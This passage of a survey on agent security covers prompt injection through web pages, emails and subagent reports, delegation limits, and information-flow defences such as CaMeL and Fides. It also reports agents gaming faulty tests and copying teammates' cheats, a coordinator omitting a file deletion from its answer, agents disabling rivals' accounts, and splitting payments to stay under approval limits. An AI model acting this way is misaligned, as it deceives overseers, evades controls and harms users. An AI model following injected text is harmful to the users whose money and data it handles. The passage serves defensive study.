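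Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Most of this resistance came from the models themselves, since only about 0.09% of attacks succeeded without the reviewer. Codex's automatic review made a larger difference with GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant permission prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any reviewer could stop a malicious software package that steals data when the agent runs what looks like a routine setup command.

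For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. Its experiment suggests that this works only if people get few requests and can judge them easily. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to read some requests with care. Sandboxing already removes many routine prompts. In the office, the harness could let the assistant pay known suppliers within set limits and ask the owner only about new payees or changed bank details, showing the proposed account number beside the one in the signed contract. She might get two requests a month, and each would show her what she needs to spot a forgery.

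## Subagents: authority and trust passed down a chain

The account number in such a request may have passed through two agents. If the caterer publishes its payment details online, the research subagent copies the number from a web page into its report, and the assistant copies it from the report into the request. The owner sees only a request from the assistant, although the account number came from a subagent that reads whatever is on the web.

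### One delegation, step by step

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to book the caterer for a party and pay the deposit. The terms are on the caterer's website, which the assistant cannot open, so it starts the subagent.

| Step | What passes between the parts | Whose authority the step uses | Who could have shaped the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes a task | A few sentences, plus any details it adds | The employee's | The employee, and anyone whose mail or file is already in the assistant's context |
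| The harness starts the subagent | Instructions, a web tool and any credential the tool needs | The firm's | The developer who set up the subagent |
| The subagent reads | Search results and web pages | The firm's web access | Anyone who can publish a page |
| The subagent reports | Its final message | None | The subagent's model and, through it, the pages' authors |
| The assistant requests a payment | A payee and an amount | The firm's, through its bank token | Everyone above |

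Agents pass authority down this chain and text back up it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) draws a separate graph for each. The delegation graph shows who passed authority to whom, and the provenance graph shows where content came from and where it can go. A check that used only the delegation graph would approve a payment to a forger, because only the provenance graph shows that the account number came from a stranger's page.

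The task can also carry private data down the chain. If an injected email leads the assistant to mention payroll figures in the task, the subagent could send them out in a web address it opens. Removing the assistant's own mail and payment tools would therefore not break up Willison's lethal trifecta if the assistant could still start a subagent with web access.

An agent can also fail to pass on a task's limits when it delegates. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user allows an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that its own permission was read-only. The finance subagent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

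### Returning values instead of text

A subagent affects the agent above it largely through what it returns. Anthropic notes that subagents can isolate untrusted content and return only structured facts. It also warns that an agent may trust a subagent's output more than a raw tool result because the output came from "us".

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around structured returns. AgentSys starts a short-lived worker for every tool call the main agent makes. Before the tool runs, the main agent must list the names and types of the fields it wants back, such as a deposit (a number) and an account (text). Hostile content in a web page therefore cannot influence which fields it chooses. Only the worker receives the tool's raw output, and it extracts those fields and returns them to the main agent.

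A worker may need more tools, and each further call starts another worker below it, so the task forms a tree with the main agent at the top. If a worker's call could change something outside, for example by sending a message, a language model called the validator has to approve it. When the validator refuses, another language model, the sanitizer, deletes anything that looks like an instruction from the raw output, and the worker tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, the worker reports a failure. Each part receives only some of the information:

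| Part | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | The user's request and the returned values | Raw tool output |
| Worker | Raw tool output, the declared fields and a list of tool calls so far | The user's request and the main agent's history |
| Validator | The user's request, the list of tool calls and the proposed call | Raw tool output |
| Sanitizer | Raw tool output | The user's request and the declared fields |

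The validator's isolation is incomplete, because a worker that has read hostile text writes the arguments of the call it proposes.

Wen and colleagues designed AgentSys to stop injected text from staying in the context. In tasks that took an undefended agent four tool calls, injections that arrived with the first result succeeded 60.5% of the time. The rate fell to 15.4% for the second result, 5.9% for the third and zero for the last. They then removed parts of AgentSys to measure what each contributed on AgentDojo. The agents in this test ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

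| Version | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |
| Validator and sanitizer, but no isolated workers | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Isolated workers only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Isolated workers, with the sanitizer applied to every output | 50.9% | 0.2% |

Isolation alone prevented most attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Sanitizing everything gave the lowest attack rate and the worst results on ordinary work, because the sanitizer also deleted information the tasks needed. The full system used 3.25 million tokens, about four times as many as the undefended agent.

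When attackers knew the design and targeted the returned fields, their overall success rate rose to 1.4% with a handwritten attack and 2.1% with an automatically refined one. In the banking tasks, which are closest to the office assistant's work, the refined attack succeeded 6.9% of the time.

The returned fields are a weak point partly because the main agent accepts any return that parses as JSON, a common format for structured data, and treats the declared fields only as guidance. A text field can also hold a whole sentence. A field with n possible values can carry at most

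log₂ n bits

of information. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight approved payees carries three, which leaves no room for an instruction. But a returned value can still be wrong. The validator does not check calls that the main agent makes itself, such as the payment, so the firm would still need its list of known payees.

Fixed fields work best for questions whose answers have a predictable form. If the employee asks which of five caterers is best, the assistant may not know in advance what information will matter. Wen and colleagues accept that the fields for such exploratory tasks may be too restrictive to be useful or too loose to be safe.

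### Reports that gain trust on the way up

A subagent that returns ordinary prose can make hostile text more persuasive. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman and colleagues, 2025) showed that hostile web pages and files could make several multi-agent systems run an attacker's code or leak private data, even when the individual agents resisted injection. A subagent might relay hostile content in an honest report that no longer made clear that a stranger had written it. The agent coordinating the work would then treat the content as information about the task and direct another agent to act on it.

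*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) found a similar weakness in single requests. Every model tested ran a harmful command when another agent asked for it, even when it had resisted the same command from a user or a retrieved document. Both papers show how trust can escalate, but they used models that are now well over a year old, so their results are poor evidence of how often this happens in current products.

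Later work suggests that asking a second subagent to check the first may not help. In one run from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked for advice from a page that also contained an injected instruction to delete a file. The first subagent deleted the file. A second, assigned to check its work, confirmed the page's contents but also followed the instruction. The coordinating agent accepted both reports, kept both subagents in charge and did not mention the deletion in its answer.

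Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of hostile pages will both miss 1% of them if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always make the same errors.

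Newer models are better at judging which agents to believe. Anthropic had models choose routes using reports from four other agents, one of which lied at a set rate. As that rate increased, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

Telling an assistant to be more suspicious could make it trust its subagents too little, and it might then ignore the one that had noticed a forged invoice. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The evidence they all shared favoured the wrong option, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. The harness can avoid depending on the model's judgment by giving a report no more trust than the least trusted page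 the subagent read. This requires trust labels that stay attached to the data as it moves between agents.

### Authority that only shrinks

Designers can limit the harm from a misled subagent by giving it less authority than its parent. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) states the rule for a chain of components s₁ to sₖ, where Cap(s) is the set of permissions that s holds:

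Cap(sₖ) ⊆ Cap(sₖ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ Cap(s₁)

No component can hold a permission that its parent lacks, however long the chain becomes.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies this rule by requiring that a child's grant not exceed its parent's in purpose, types of data, operations or destinations, and that it allow fewer further delegations. For example, an agent that may summarise confidential contracts and send the results to the user or to internal systems could start a subagent to format the summary, with permission only to change the text and return it to the user. If the parent tried to add an outside web address as a destination, the software would reject the grant before the subagent began work.

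These limits hold even if an attacker fully controls the subagent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a subagent that should only analyse a document but tries to write to the user's mailbox. The software blocks the attempt because the grant did not include the mailbox, and it records the chain of grants so an auditor can see where the subagent exceeded its authority.

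The office assistant breaks the rule, because its subagent can read the web and the assistant can't. The firm could comply by giving the assistant web access too, but then the agent that makes payments would read strangers' pages directly. It would be safer to treat the firm, not the assistant, as the source of the subagent's web access. The harness would grant the web tool to the subagent, and the assistant could only ask the subagent for research.

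Narrower grants also do not control what a parent tells its subagent. In most capability systems, the agent holding a grant decides how much of it to pass on. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes that the data's owner set a limit on every subagent's access, with the holder free to grant less. But it concedes that the parent can look up the information and paste it into the subagent's prompt. For example, a subagent that cannot open the payroll file still receives someone's salary if the parent includes it in the task.

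### Records of who authorised what

The bank or other service at the end of a chain may need to verify every earlier grant when it receives a request. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent that delegates signs the new grant. The verifying software works back from the last grant to the first, checking that each has a valid signature, is no wider than its parent, and has not been revoked. It repeats these checks for every request instead of relying on an earlier result.

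Other proposals put similar information in the token itself. Surapani and colleagues describe macaroons, tokens to which an agent can add restrictions, such as a time limit or a named recipient, before passing them on. The Agent Identity Protocol combines identity, narrowed authority and evidence of each step in one chain of tokens. For the deposit, such a chain could record that the employee allowed the assistant to pay the caterer up to 500 euros by Friday, and that the assistant allowed a payments subagent to pay 300 euros once.

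A valid chain does not prove that the original grant was sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a language model may choose the scope of a grant, while cryptography only prevents later agents from widening it. If the model misread the employee's request and allowed 5,000 euros, every signature in the chain would still be valid.

The proposals differ more about what should happen when circumstances change during a task. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the maximum authority a grant confers from the part an agent may currently use. If the assistant showed signs of following an injection, the harness could immediately restrict its subagents without revoking their credentials. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) stores delegations in a graph that can change while the agents run, and lets a grant depend on a condition, such as a region. If two assistants share a research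 subagent and the owner shuts down one assistant, the other should be able to keep using the subagent. VERA, a system described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, handles this case by keeping a shared agent's access while at least one independent chain of authority remains valid.

Most of this is still at the proposal stage. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that reliably trace each action to a person, limit it to what that person delegated and let them contest it afterwards. Large cloud platforms can restrict which categories of tools an agent may call, but the service at the end of the chain receives the agent's identity and not the limits its user set. Researchers also have not settled how to describe a task precisely enough for software to enforce and clearly enough for the person approving it to understand.

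### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Agents can also change one another's behaviour without passing on any authority. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Its instructions were not to write code to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

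In the team experiments, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. The rates below come from four experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work from teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
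| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents treated the acceptance of a cheat much like permission to cheat, but even a rejected cheat showed them a method that worked. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw them cheated too. Bad work can therefore spread even when a reviewer correctly rejects it, if other agents can read the rejected version.

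Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. On the first problem, where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the planted records, because Vaid did not control which neighbours cheated, apart from the one planted cheater. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

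The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. GPT-5.6 Terra cheated in 17% of cases when it could not see an accepted cheat and in 58% when it could. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a developer cannot assume that one company's models will not copy cheats. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

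Someone who tested GPT-5.6 Luna by itself would have measured a cheating rate of 7% and missed the 94%. This gap matters more in larger teams because only one agent has to cheat first. If each of 16 agents independently had a 7% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheating would be 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%, and the shared record could then influence the rest. This calculation is only an illustration, since the share of agents that cheated with an empty record ranged from almost zero to 33% across the team experiments.

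Developers can still learn a lot from testing one agent at a time, as long as its context includes what other agents might have written. In many of Vaid's experiments, the teammates were only entries in a planted file. Even without teammates, an added sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 agents to cheat. But developers need to test a live team to learn how often a first cheat arises or what agents will write to one another, because a planted file cannot show either.

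Warnings helped most before the cheat was accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread between agents through messages and memory files. They had more success with warnings: a brief one about such ideas in agents' standing instructions made the agents almost completely immune. They also found that harmful ideas spread less easily than harmless ones, and they consider the overall risk real but currently limited. A standing warning works only for problems that someone has foreseen, whereas Vaid's honest agents could warn about a flaw they had just found.

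### Agents that share only a service

Some agents affect one another through a service that nobody intended to link them. OpenAI meant its test containers to be separate, but the agents in them exchanged notes through the package service. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misbehaviour that seems to have spread through these notes. It is unclear how much the notes contributed, because agents were unlikely to find them unless they were already looking for a way to cheat.

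A shared library had a similar effect among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to the library, so agents that searched it for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

Agents can come into conflict through a shared server. Anthropic assigned three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. They soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and began disabling one another's accounts and stopping one another's programs. In 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed on a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Testing any of these agents alone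 would not have revealed this behaviour.

For testing, agents belong to one system if one can write something that another will read and act on. To avoid including everyone who publishes on the web, a tester can count only services that the organisation running the agents can clear, monitor or restrict, and treat everything else as untrusted input. By this rule, OpenAI's package service is part of the system. The public site where AISI's agents left messages for later runs is outside it, although AISI could still restrict what its agents post there.

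Agents can share a service without belonging to the same chain of authority. Suppose two employees each have an office assistant, and both assistants read the firm's payment log. One splits a 900-euro bill into two payments of 450 to stay under the approval limit, and the log marks both as accepted. The other assistant may then do the same, although nobody has given it new permission and a delegation record would show nothing unusual. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes checks that the agents cannot see. Here, the harness could add up recent payments to each supplier before writing "accepted" in the log.

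## Information-flow control: tracking what influenced an action

A delegation record shows who authorised a payment, but not whose words led the assistant to request it. Information-flow control tracks the words as well, because the labels it puts on data pass to anything the agent derives from that data. The method is about fifty years old, and researchers have recently adapted it to language model agents.

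### Labels and how they combine

In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed that a system's labels should form a lattice. The labels are ordered, and a ⊑ b means that data with label a may flow to a place with label b. Any two labels a and b also have a join, a ⊔ b, the least restrictive label that both may flow to.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of an agent's data two labels. The trust label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. The secrecy label is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high), with L ⊑ H. Untrusted ranks above trusted because it is more restrictive. The agent may use trusted data for anything, but untrusted data only for some things.

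When the agent derives a value z from x and y, the harness gives it the join of their labels:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Data that combines several sources therefore takes the more restrictive label of each type. If the office assistant writes a note that draws on a secret contract the firm trusts (T, H) and a stranger's public web page (U, L), the note is labeled (U, H).

A firm with several employees needs more than two levels of secrecy, so a secrecy label can instead list the people who may read the data. The join of two labels then keeps only the names on both lists. If the owner, the employee and the caterer may read the contract, and the owner and the bookkeeper may read the payroll file, only the owner may read a note that draws on both.

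Labels are hard to track precisely through a language model, because any part of the context may affect any part of the output. Systems usually give the output the join of all the labels in the context, so after one untrusted email enters the context, everything the model writes is labeled untrusted, including its tool calls.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic checks before a call. For an action with consequences, such as a payment, the decision to call the tool and all the arguments must be trusted:

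ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argument n) = T

For a call that sends data out, every recipient must be a permitted reader. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers, the check is R ⊆ S.

### Noninterference and a weaker substitute

The strongest property that labels could secure is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can observe. For secrecy, let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of a system's data that differ only in their secrets, which we write as d₁ =_L d₂. A program P satisfies noninterference if

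d₁ =_L d₂ ⟹ P(d₁) =_L P(d₂)

In words, changing the secrets changes nothing that an outsider can observe. In the version for trust, changing the untrusted data changes no trusted action. If a firm's assistant satisfied this version, replacing a stranger's email with any other email would leave the firm's payments exactly the same. Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form for PerMIT, with an exception for whatever passes the gate.

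The definition needs adjusting because a language model's output is partly random and an agent may never finish. Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of single outcomes, and ignore differences in whether the program finishes. They prove that only inputs labeled n or lower can influence a result labeled n.

Costa and colleagues settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy. It prevents secret data from flowing directly into a public place, but it does not prevent an observer from inferring secrets from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the assistant writes to the caterer only if the payroll file shows enough money for a party. The message contains no payroll data, but the caterer learns something from receiving it. To prevent this too, the harness would have to forbid nearly every outwardly visible action after any call that could read a secret, so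 an assistant that had opened one confidential file could no longer send mail.

### CaMeL: the plan comes before the data

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, with one model that plans and another that reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a paper co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, describe how it works:

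1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that contains every tool call the task may need.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores each tool's result in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. If a step requires understanding some text, such as finding the total in an invoice, the program sends the variable to a second model. This quarantined model has no tools.
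4. The interpreter records where each value came from and which other values it depends on. CaMeL's designers call this information "capabilities", although here it works more like a label than like a token that grants access.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their origins against a policy.

An instruction hidden in an email reaches only the quarantined model. The program treats that model's answer as data, so the email cannot add a step the program lacks, such as forwarding the inbox. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity.

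Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the planning model's program runs. If the program pays an invoice that matches the quote and otherwise asks the employee, a forger who knows the quote can trigger the payment by copying the amount.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter, where Garby and colleagues found two weaknesses. First, the interpreter does not track the influence of a condition when its branch does not run. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to false, then changes it to true if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, "urgent" keeps its trusted label even though its value depends on the email. Second, CaMeL retries after a failure, and the pattern of failures can reveal hidden information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as exceptions make programs hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler language designed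 for security.

### Fides: one step at a time

Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop. The planning model chooses a tool call, receives the result and chooses again. The difference is in how the harness handles results:

1. The harness compares the label of each field in a result with the label of the context. If adding the field would make the context's label more restrictive, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
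2. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask a quarantined model a question about it. The answer goes into a new variable, with the joined labels of everything used to produce it.
3. The model can also open a variable. The context then takes on the label of the contents, so a later payment would fail the check.
4. The harness checks each call against the policy for that tool.

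CaMeL's planning model must therefore plan for everything before it has seen any data, while the one in Fides can revise its plan after each result. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out a drawback of this flexibility. Once an agent using Fides reads a stranger's email, it can't take consequential actions for the rest of the task.

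Fides can reduce this trade-off by limiting the answers the quarantined model can give, much as AgentSys limits what its workers return. For example, a policy may let the agent create a calendar event after reading a yes-or-no answer about whether an email requests a meeting, even though the email's author controls that answer.

### A forged invoice under the published rules

Suppose the employee types "pay the caterer's latest invoice", and a forger has sent an email that looks like the caterer's but gives a different account number. This example uses Fides's default labels, under which the user's messages are trusted and public, text that outsiders can write is untrusted, and an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients.

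| Data | How the harness gets the label | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Default for user messages | T | Anyone |
| The email's text, hidden in a variable | Outsiders can write it | U | The forger and the employee |
| The account number and amount | Join of the context and the email: T ⊔ U | U | The forger and the employee |
| The decision to pay | The context holds only trusted text | T | Anyone |

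The general rule joins the labels of the decision and its two arguments. Since T ⊔ U ⊔ U = U, the harness blocks the payment. A different rule or a different source for the account number can change the result:

| What the harness does with the email | Label of the decision | Label of the account number | What the rule requires to be trusted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds it to the context | U | U | The decision and all arguments | Blocked |
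| Hides it in a variable | T | U | The decision and all arguments | Blocked |
| Hides it in a variable | T | U | Only the decision | Money goes to the forger |
| Hides it, and takes the account number from the firm's own records | T | T | The decision and the account number | Money goes to the caterer |

The third row uses the rule that Costa and colleagues applied to bank transfers in their tests. This rule does not check the labels of the arguments, so the agent can complete more tasks but can also pay any account named in the email. Costa and colleagues note that a firm could require trusted arguments where needed. The rules in the first two rows would also block a genuine invoice, because the check depends on who could have written the account number, not on whether the number is correct. In the fourth row, the amount still comes from the email, so the firm could pay the right supplier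 too much.

CaMeL gives the same results for the same reasons. Its program would contain a payment from the start, and the forged account number would reach that payment as data. Without a policy on where payees may come from, the forger would get the money even though the email never changed the program.

The secrecy label matters if the email also asks for a copy of the signed contract. If only the owner and the employee may read the contract, the forger is not a permitted reader, and the second check fails. In Fides's tests, outgoing mail needed to pass either this check or the one for a trusted decision, not both. An employee could therefore still have the assistant send the contract to a new partner, but instructions in an email the assistant had read could not make it do so.

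### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the chat service Slack. In the version that Peters-Gill and colleagues used, it has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker's goals. Each attack test pairs a task with a goal from the same environment, which gives

40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 = 949 pairs

The attacker's text appears in something the agent reads during the task, such as an email. Software then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of tasks completed, and the attack success rate is the share of attacker's goals achieved.

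Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models, after dividing AgentDojo's tools among subagents. They used no policies, so any protection came from the fixed plans. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that drop came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose undefended rates were 36.1% and 24.6%. The undefended rate was 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced utility by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

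The strongest models therefore completed noticeably less useful work in exchange for stopping attacks that rarely succeeded anyway. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero attack success rate may be specific to those attacks. In Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, attackers could adapt and had some success against every model.

The remaining 0.2% all came from one flaw. The coordinating agent put text from a tool into its instructions to a subagent, and the subagent's planning model treated those instructions as a trusted request. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A planted database entry led the notification subagent to also email the summary to an outsider, although each agent ran CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild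 assumptions, any such hierarchy that has a tool with untrusted output can fail this way. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It stopped every attack and lowered utility on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points.

In tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against Fides without policy checks, and none against Fides with the checks. The last result was almost guaranteed, because they had marked every field that AgentDojo uses for attacks as untrusted. A firm has to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where an attack will come from.

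In tests without attacks on o1, a reasoning model from 2024, how much information-flow control hindered ordinary work depended heavily on the type of task. In a data-dependent task, the agent has to read a result before it can choose its next step.

| Environment | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | Fides, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
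| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Across the four environments, utility averaged about 84% without checks, 44% when the harness only added labels and checks to an ordinary agent, and 61% with Fides. Hiding untrusted text, as Fides does, thus recovered less than half of the utility lost to the checks.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

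Fides failed many banking tasks by design. Several tasks ask the agent to open a file and do whatever it contains, and the harness cannot distinguish such a file from an attack by its label. CaMeL has a stricter form of this problem because its planning model has to foresee every step. Peters-Gill and colleagues trace most of CaMeL's failed tasks to plans that it could not revise. In some runs, a subagent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the fixed program continued unchanged. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version for agents that work by looking at a screen, in which the planning model writes all its loops and branches before it has seen the first screenshot.

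One response is to let the agent ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. Kolluri and colleagues did this in Prudentia, a version of Fides whose planning model is given the labels and policies. Suppose a harmless email contains a list of ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. Asking the user to endorse the list would take one approval, instead of the ten needed if the agent simply read the email.

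Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to information-flow control because they compared protected agents that worked entirely alone with unprotected agents that, in practice, would stop for approval before each consequential action. With o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that asked for approval before each such action needed about 48 approvals, while Fides needed about 19 and Prudentia about 17. The ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 59.1% for Prudentia.

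The argument is persuasive for firms that already use approval prompts, because labels let them ask less often. However, the tests assume that people approve every harmless action and stop every attack. Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through. An endorsement also covers more than a single approval does, so someone who endorsed a forged to-do list would authorise all ten actions at once.

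In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) respond by changing what counts as trusted during the task. They criticise defences that trust only a fixed set of sources, such as the user's request. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a table on a website with login details from a local file, and a defence that trusts only the request blocks the agent from entering the details because they came from the file. CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 longer tasks in which outside sources often contain instructions the agent needs.

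ATrust starts with the user's request as its trusted material. After each tool result, a small trained model splits the text into pieces and adds those the task needs to the trusted material, which it then uses to evaluate the next result. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, ATrust reduced the attack success rate from 37.80% to 4.37% and raised utility by 10%.

These results support the complaint about excessive blocking, but ATrust gives up the main advantage of labels because it relies on a model's judgment of relevance to decide whether to trust text, and an attacker can try to influence that judgment. An instruction to forward the inbox is irrelevant to paying an invoice, so ATrust can reasonably discard it. But a new account number for the caterer is relevant to the payment, so ATrust could trust it even if an attacker supplied it.

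### Labels that spread

An agent that reads many sources soon has an untrusted or secret context. Suppose one item in ten that the assistant reads is untrusted, and the items are independent. The chance that its context is still trusted after n items is

0.9ⁿ

which is about 35% after ten items and 12% after twenty. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that labels become useless once every piece of data has all of them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) likewise warns that it can make agents unusable unless software can safely relax some labels.

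In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much improving system design could help. They simulated groups of agents sharing tasks of 20 tool calls, without running any language models. Some calls introduced a sensitive label that stayed with every agent it reached. Agents that could contact each other directly spread the label least, because no other agent had to relay their messages. With four sensitive calls per task, routing messages through one central agent exposed about five percentage points more of the tool calls than an ideal layout.

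Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the spread, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped too. None of these changes stopped the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need ways to remove labels. Their simulated agents could neither remove labels nor hide data in variables, so the results describe a stricter system than Fides.

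Another option is to track influence more precisely. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in 2,103 families of open-source projects and found that between 12% and 14% of the inputs that programs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output. The usual rule, which gives the output every input's label, was therefore right for most inputs.

Their tool, Sightline, analyzes the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word of the output draws on earlier words. They prove that small changes in an input can affect the output only through attention, but that an input can receive very little attention and still determine the output. Sightline therefore learns from examples which inputs to ignore. When set to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed between 44% and 66% of the false ones. In a test with an agent, it removed about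 half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through.

The 1% is an average over calls like those Sightline learned from. An attacker has good reason to write text unlike the text in those calls, so a firm would take a larger risk by removing labels before a payment than before an internal summary.

### Influence through meaning and memory

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems such as Fides miss much of the influence that outside text has on an agent's actions. It describes three ways that this influence can occur. The agent may reword the text, so that none of the original phrases remain. The text may affect only which tool the agent chooses, and not the arguments the agent passes to it. Or the agent may store the text in memory and use it in a later session, after the labels have been lost.

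Their system, NeuroTaint, searches an agent's logs for all three after the task has finished. It compares meanings to find reworded text and keeps a graph of sources that persists between sessions. To detect an influence on a decision, it replaces the suspect text with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have made the same call.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent-building kits. About 92% of the influences it reported were real, and it found about 94% of all real influences. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for Fides.

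The comparison is less damaging to Fides than it looks. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the same three types of influence, and scored how well each system identified the source behind an action. Fides only has to decide whether to allow the action, which is easier. In one scenario, a poisoned search result leads an agent to call a different tool. Under Fides's published rules, once the agent reads that result, its context is untrusted, and the harness blocks any consequential call whether or not the result caused it. This crude rule works for both rewording and changed decisions, but it also blocks harmless work, and NeuroTaint's precision would help there.

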